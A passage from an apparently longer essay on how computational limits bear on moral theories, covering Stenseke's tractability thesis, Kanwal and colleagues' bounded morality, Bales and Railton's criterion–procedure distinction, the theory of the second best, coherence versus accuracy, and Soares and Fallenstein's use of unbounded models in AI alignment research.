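The argument is stronger when it concerns methods rather than single acts. No algorithm gives the right verdict on every heater, so nobody can have a method that always finds the right act. A theory that required people to have such a method would require the impossible. But most theories require only the right acts, and a very lucky person could do the right thing all their life.

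### Fitting moral theories to limited agents

According to Stenseke's *Moral Tractability Thesis*, tractability constrains moral behaviour, moral problem-solving and moral thought. The thesis extends the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij's *tractable cognition thesis*, which says that a theory of a mental ability is inadequate if it implies that the ability takes an infeasible amount of computation. For example, people recognize a face in under a second, so a theory on which this takes centuries must be wrong. Van Rooij allows the computation to grow extremely fast with one feature of a problem if that feature stays small in practice. The number of conflicts among a person's beliefs might be such a feature.

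Stenseke applies the thesis to moral theories as well as to minds. A theory meant to guide action shouldn't require its followers to solve problems they can't solve, and we should revise it if it does. The thesis is also relevant to blame. If a doctor makes a harmful decision when she had enough time, memory and knowledge to make a better one, she has less of an excuse.

The argument is weaker when extended from minds to morals. People recognize faces, so whatever they do to recognize them must be feasible. We can't similarly infer that finding the right act is feasible, because we don't know that people reliably do what is right. Stenseke also limits the demand to theories that aim to guide action, so a theory that only states what makes acts right need not meet it.

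It would be odd if rightness depended on computing power. Suppose the foundation with its list of projects ought to fund the best set its computer can find. A faster computer would then change which projects it ought to fund, even though the costs and the people in need stayed the same. It makes more sense to take the computer's limits into account when we judge the foundation's staff.

In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault give a more detailed account of limited moral agents. They describe a moral problem as a network of people or groups who affect one another. *Breadth* is the number of people, groups and connections that an agent tracks, and *depth* is the number of steps ahead that it considers. With a fixed amount of computation, more breadth means less depth. For example, if the computation needed to look ahead grows with the square of the depth, an agent with a large amount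 of computation that tracks four times as much can look only about half as far ahead.

Their example is an online platform with two extremists, two moderates and a user who connects them. Polarization spreads through the network, and sanctions cause resentment that fades slowly. The platform can sanction only the extremists or the connector as well. Higher scores are better:

| Steps considered | Sanction extremists only | Sanction connector too |
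|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | **−0.088** |
| 10 | **−0.581** | −0.715 |
| all | **−0.634** | −0.955 |

A planner that looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector too, because the backlash comes later than that. Its *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible result, is about 0.32. A planner with too little breadth can make the same mistake if it treats the extremists and the connector as one group, because it then has to sanction all of them or none.

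Kanwal and colleagues interpret the main ethical theories as ways of allocating limited computation. Utilitarians consider many people at moderate depth, contractualists consider a few people's objections in depth, and virtue ethicists rely on trained habits without looking ahead. People who share the same values may therefore disagree because they simplify the problem differently. This explains some disagreements, but the framework scores every strategy by the same measure of welfare, and a Kantian who refuses to lie doesn't regard honesty as an efficient way to increase welfare.

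The framework also keeps the unreachable standard. It measures regret against an imagined agent that represents everyone and reasons without limit, and it defines moral progress as a reduction in expected regret with the same budget. So Kanwal and colleagues treat the unbounded ideal as the criterion and the bounded strategies as decision procedures.

### Bales and Railton on criterion and procedure

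The philosopher R. Eugene Bales defended this division in 1971. Critics had rejected act utilitarianism because nobody has time to work out the consequences of every option. Bales replied that they had mistaken a criterion of rightness for a decision procedure. Similarly, the best investment is the one that will earn the most, even though investors can't look up future prices.

Railton developed the idea in 1984 with the example of Juan, who makes an extra trip to see his wife Linda in another city because she seems unhappy. The money could have paid for a charity to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Juan acts out of love and doesn't calculate. The trip may be wrong by a consequentialist criterion, but Juan may still have the character he should have by that criterion, because people who are ready to abandon those they love whenever doing so would produce more good might do less good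 over a lifetime. Railton adds the condition that Juan would try to change if he came to believe that his way of living did more harm than good.

This answers the argument from "ought implies can" as long as people can tell at least roughly which habits do well by the criterion. Railton can appeal to common experience of marriages and friendships, but for some criteria nobody has comparable experience.

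### When the criterion has to go into a machine

A machine can only run procedures. Its engineers can leave the criterion out of the program and install a procedure they expect to score well by that criterion. The machine then resembles Juan, except that it lacks his readiness to change, so the engineers have to notice when the procedure stops working. Alternatively, they can write the criterion's definition into the program and have the machine estimate what the definition implies, as Christiano proposed.

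The second approach has a problem that gets worse as the machine considers more options. Suppose 1,000 plans are all worth exactly 50, and the machine's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The plan that looks best will typically have an estimated value of about 82. With only four plans, it would be about 60. This overestimate does no harm if the plans are equally good. But if the machine's estimates are less accurate for some plans, its largest overestimates will tend to be of those plans, and it will often choose them. A machine with correct probabilities would allow for this, but those probabilities would have to account for how unreliable its estimates are.

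Bales's distinction still holds for machines, but it is less reassuring. A person with imperfect habits usually chooses among a few familiar options, while a machine may search millions that nobody has tried. Its engineers therefore need much better evidence that its procedure performs well by the criterion.

### When no one can tell how well a procedure does

Such evidence can exist even if the criterion is uncomputable. Suppose one clinic simulates a heater's program for a day and rejects the heater if the program stops. A second clinic does the same for a year. Neither rejects a safe heater, and the second rejects every dangerous heater the first rejects and perhaps more. Leaving aside the delay, the second procedure is at least as good in every case, and we can prove this without knowing which programs stop.

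A third clinic accepts a heater only if someone has proved that its program runs forever. It never causes an explosion, but it leaves some patients cold by rejecting safe heaters. Whether it does better than the second clinic depends on how many of the remaining programs will eventually stop. An explosion would reveal a mistake by the second clinic, but nothing would ever reveal that the third clinic had rejected a safe heater if nobody could prove the heater was safe.

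A criterion that allowed no comparisons between procedures might still be right, just as there is a true answer to how many dinosaurs ever lived, although nobody will find it out. But Railton's defence would no longer work, because nobody would have reason to think that one way of living does better by the criterion than another. People who accepted the criterion would have to choose how to live on other grounds. The universal prior comes close to being such a criterion in some respects, since Neth's dilemma means that two computable approximations may disagree forever.

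Zenil (2018), in *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, takes the unusual view that uncomputable ethical frameworks are desirable. Zenil wants a framework for large, long-term questions to offer "non-teleological direction and open-ended meaning", which means it shouldn't aim at a final state that people could calculate and reach. Simpler, computable versions would guide everyday decisions.

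One of Zenil's examples is an ethics based on Charles Bennett's *logical depth*, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description. A row of identical bricks and a random scatter of bricks both have little depth, while a living thing has a lot. An ethics that aims to increase logical depth favours museums and scientific research. It gives little guidance about torturing an animal or killing a neighbour, and it might even favour Bitcoin mining, which does a lot of computation but wastes electricity.

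Zenil acknowledges that this kind of ethics can lead to inaction and to dogmatism, because its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying that we can't see the whole plan. These are serious problems for a standard that nobody can check. The supposed benefit, that it gives life an open-ended meaning, also doesn't depend on uncomputability. The goal "write as many good poems as possible" has no final state, even if anyone can count the good poems. The rule "never start a machine that will run forever" is uncomputable but hardly gives life that kind of meaning.

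### Meeting more of an ideal's conditions

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when we can't reach an ideal, it can be a mistake to get as close to it as we can. Suppose the best outcome satisfies several conditions, and something prevents us from satisfying one of them. According to their *theory of the second best*, the best outcome still available will often violate some of the other conditions too.

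Suppose 100 commuters in a city take the car or the bus, whichever is cheaper. Ten other people have no car and each value a bus trip at $6, so they would take the bus only if the fare were below $6. A car trip costs society $10, including congestion and pollution, and a bus trip costs $8. Ideally, everyone would pay the full cost of their trip. But drivers pay only $6, and the law forbids a congestion charge.

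| Driver pays | Bus fare | Result | Net cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $8 | 100 commuters take the bus | $800 |
| $6 | $8 | 100 commuters drive | $1,000 |
| $6 | $5 | 110 people take the bus | $820 |

The first row is the ideal. The second satisfies one of its two conditions, since bus passengers pay the full cost. The third satisfies neither, but is much better than the second. Its net cost is $880 for the bus trips minus the $60 value of the ten extra trips. By raising the fare from $5 to $8, the city would satisfy one more condition but make things worse by $180.

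*What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* (Daoust 2024) argues that this is likely to happen when factors strengthen, replace or cancel one another. Cars and buses, for example, replace one another. But if two clinics treat separate patients and don't compete for money or staff, improving one helps no matter how badly the other is run.

The political philosopher David Wiens argues in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* that the theorem also applies to abstract moral and political principles, because the mathematics doesn't depend on its economic interpretation. In an ideal trial, for example, both lawyers would present the evidence impartially. If the prosecutor presents only one side, a defence lawyer who becomes impartial satisfies one more condition of the ideal, but the court may convict more innocent people. The judge who knew two of the sick woman's three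 genetic markers similarly had more of the ideal observer's knowledge but reached a worse verdict.

According to Lipsey (2012), the theorem's lesson is that the effect of any one policy change on welfare depends on the context. The theorem doesn't show that getting closer to an ideal is usually harmful. Lipsey's paper, *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, criticizes the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who argued that when we can reach neither the best nor the second-best outcome, satisfying the ideal conditions one at a time is the best policy under quite general assumptions. In the city, we know enough to do better than Ng's rule. But a moral agent facing an unfamiliar problem may not know which conditions interact, and then can't use the theorem to decide which of them to break.

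### When getting closer does help

Some ways of approaching an ideal are provably beneficial. In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017), Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel showed that when a person's degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, certain ways of reducing this incoherence always make the beliefs more accurate, given suitable measures of incoherence and accuracy.

Suppose Ben is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. The nearest coherent beliefs are 50% and 50%. We can measure his inaccuracy by adding the squared differences between his confidence in each statement and its truth value, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. His score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. It falls to 0.505 if he moves halfway to coherence, at 55% and 55%, and to 0.5 if he moves all the way. So each step toward coherence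 makes him more accurate in either case.

De Bona and Staffel later showed that one way of approaching coherence also reduces a person's exposure to guaranteed loss. If Ben is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't, he would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for one that returns $1 if it doesn't. He is sure to lose 20 cents, but would lose only 10 if he moved halfway to coherence.

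Whether Ben becomes more accurate depends on which coherent beliefs he moves towards. If he became certain of rain, his beliefs would be coherent, but his inaccuracy would rise to 2 if it stayed dry. Babic objects that comparisons of rationality between incoherent people depend too much on luck. That is a problem for ranking different people, but Ben is still guaranteed to improve as he moves towards the nearest coherent beliefs.

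This doesn't contradict the theory of the second best, because De Bona and Staffel measure distance from the ideal instead of counting how many of its conditions a person meets. Daoust applies the theory to a thinker called Anna, whose degrees of belief should satisfy two requirements. Her total squared deviation from these requirements should ideally be zero. When an obstacle rules out one of the ideal relations among her degrees of belief, the lowest deviation she can reach is about 0.02, and reaching it requires breaking another of those relations. She therefore gets closest to the ideal by satisfying fewer of its conditions than she could.

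The result is hard to extend to ethics. Checking whether degrees of belief in many logically connected statements are coherent is NP-hard, so people may be unable to find the nearest coherent set. The result also relies on accuracy as a measure of success separate from coherence, and moral beliefs can be accurate only if there are moral truths. Thagard and Verbeurgt's networks had no measure of success other than coherence, so Millgram's objection to near-optimal answers still applies to them.

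David Thorstad doubts that people with limited resources should try to be as coherent as possible. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* gives the example of someone choosing between three cars with automatic transmissions:

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

A buyer who always takes the cheapest automatic car has consistent preferences, but ends up with the one-star car to save $1,200. A more sensible buyer ignores price differences under $1,000 and looks at safety instead. She prefers car A to B and B to C, because each is safer and costs less than $1,000 more. But A costs $1,200 more than C, so she prefers C to A, and her preferences are circular. Her rule usually leads to better decisions than the first buyer's, but her preferences are less coherent. Strict priorities in ethics,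 such as always counting lives before pain, are like the first buyer's rule in that they are consistent but can lead to worse decisions.

Thorstad finds the same tradeoff when people decide how often to reconsider a choice. Someone may choose a breakfast cereal carefully, buy it out of habit for months while the boxes shrink and the price rises, then reconsider and switch. Her choice that week conflicts with her choice the week before, although nothing about the cereals changed between the two weeks. She could avoid the conflict by never reconsidering, but then she would keep buying the worse cereal.

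De Bona and Staffel's results concern beliefs at a given moment, while Thorstad's argument concerns the methods that produce beliefs and decisions. Both can be right, because a method that makes people more coherent may also make them ignore useful information. Thorstad claims only that this tradeoff is common, and concedes that measuring it over a whole lifetime might be impossible. The buyer choosing between three cars could compare all of them and remove the circle in her preferences, but it is harder to do that for all the decisions she will ever make.

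### Unlimited computing power as a way to understand a problem

An uncomputable model can also be useful to researchers who don't regard it as a moral standard. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the AI alignment researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014) defend such models as a way to find out exactly what problem a practical system should solve.

Soares and Fallenstein's main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play it, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution: follow every possible move and reply to the end of the game, then work backwards to find the best move. No computer can search the whole tree of moves, but the description made clear what a practical chess program approximates. Soares and Fallenstein argue that it would be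 hard to justify confidence in a chess heuristic without first understanding the ideal solution.

Researchers who take this approach often conclude that we don't yet understand a problem if we couldn't solve it even with unlimited computing power. For example, suppose we want an AI to make as much diamond as possible, and we define diamond by the arrangement of its atoms. The AI finds a program that predicts the world perfectly, but the program describes quantum states instead of atoms. More computing power doesn't help the AI determine which of those states count as diamond. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating a person's values from their mistakes is similar, since it remains even if an observer knows everything the person would do.

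The test can show that something is missing, but passing it doesn't make the ideal solution a good guide for limited agents. Critics reply that a theory of bounded reasoning should start from the bounds, because some problems disappear when computation is unlimited. Suppose a paramedic has a 70% chance of choosing the best hospital now and a 75% chance after another minute of thought, but the delay lowers the patient's chance of survival by ten percentage points. A theory of unlimited reasoners can't help with this choice, because their thinking takes no time. Herbert Simon, who founded the study of bounded rationality, argued for studying how people deliberate as well as what they conclude. Soares and Fallenstein accept part of this point, since their list of open problems includes reasoning with limited deductive ability.

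Another danger is taking a limit too early, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes blamed for many paradoxes in probability theory. Comparing the infinite totals of two endless futures makes this mistake. The overtaking criterion avoids it by comparing their running totals instead.

Some researchers therefore accept an unbounded model only if ordinary programs approach it as their computing power grows. Programs can approach AIXI in this way if we require only near-optimal acts, but they can't approach a complete and impartial ranking of infinite futures.
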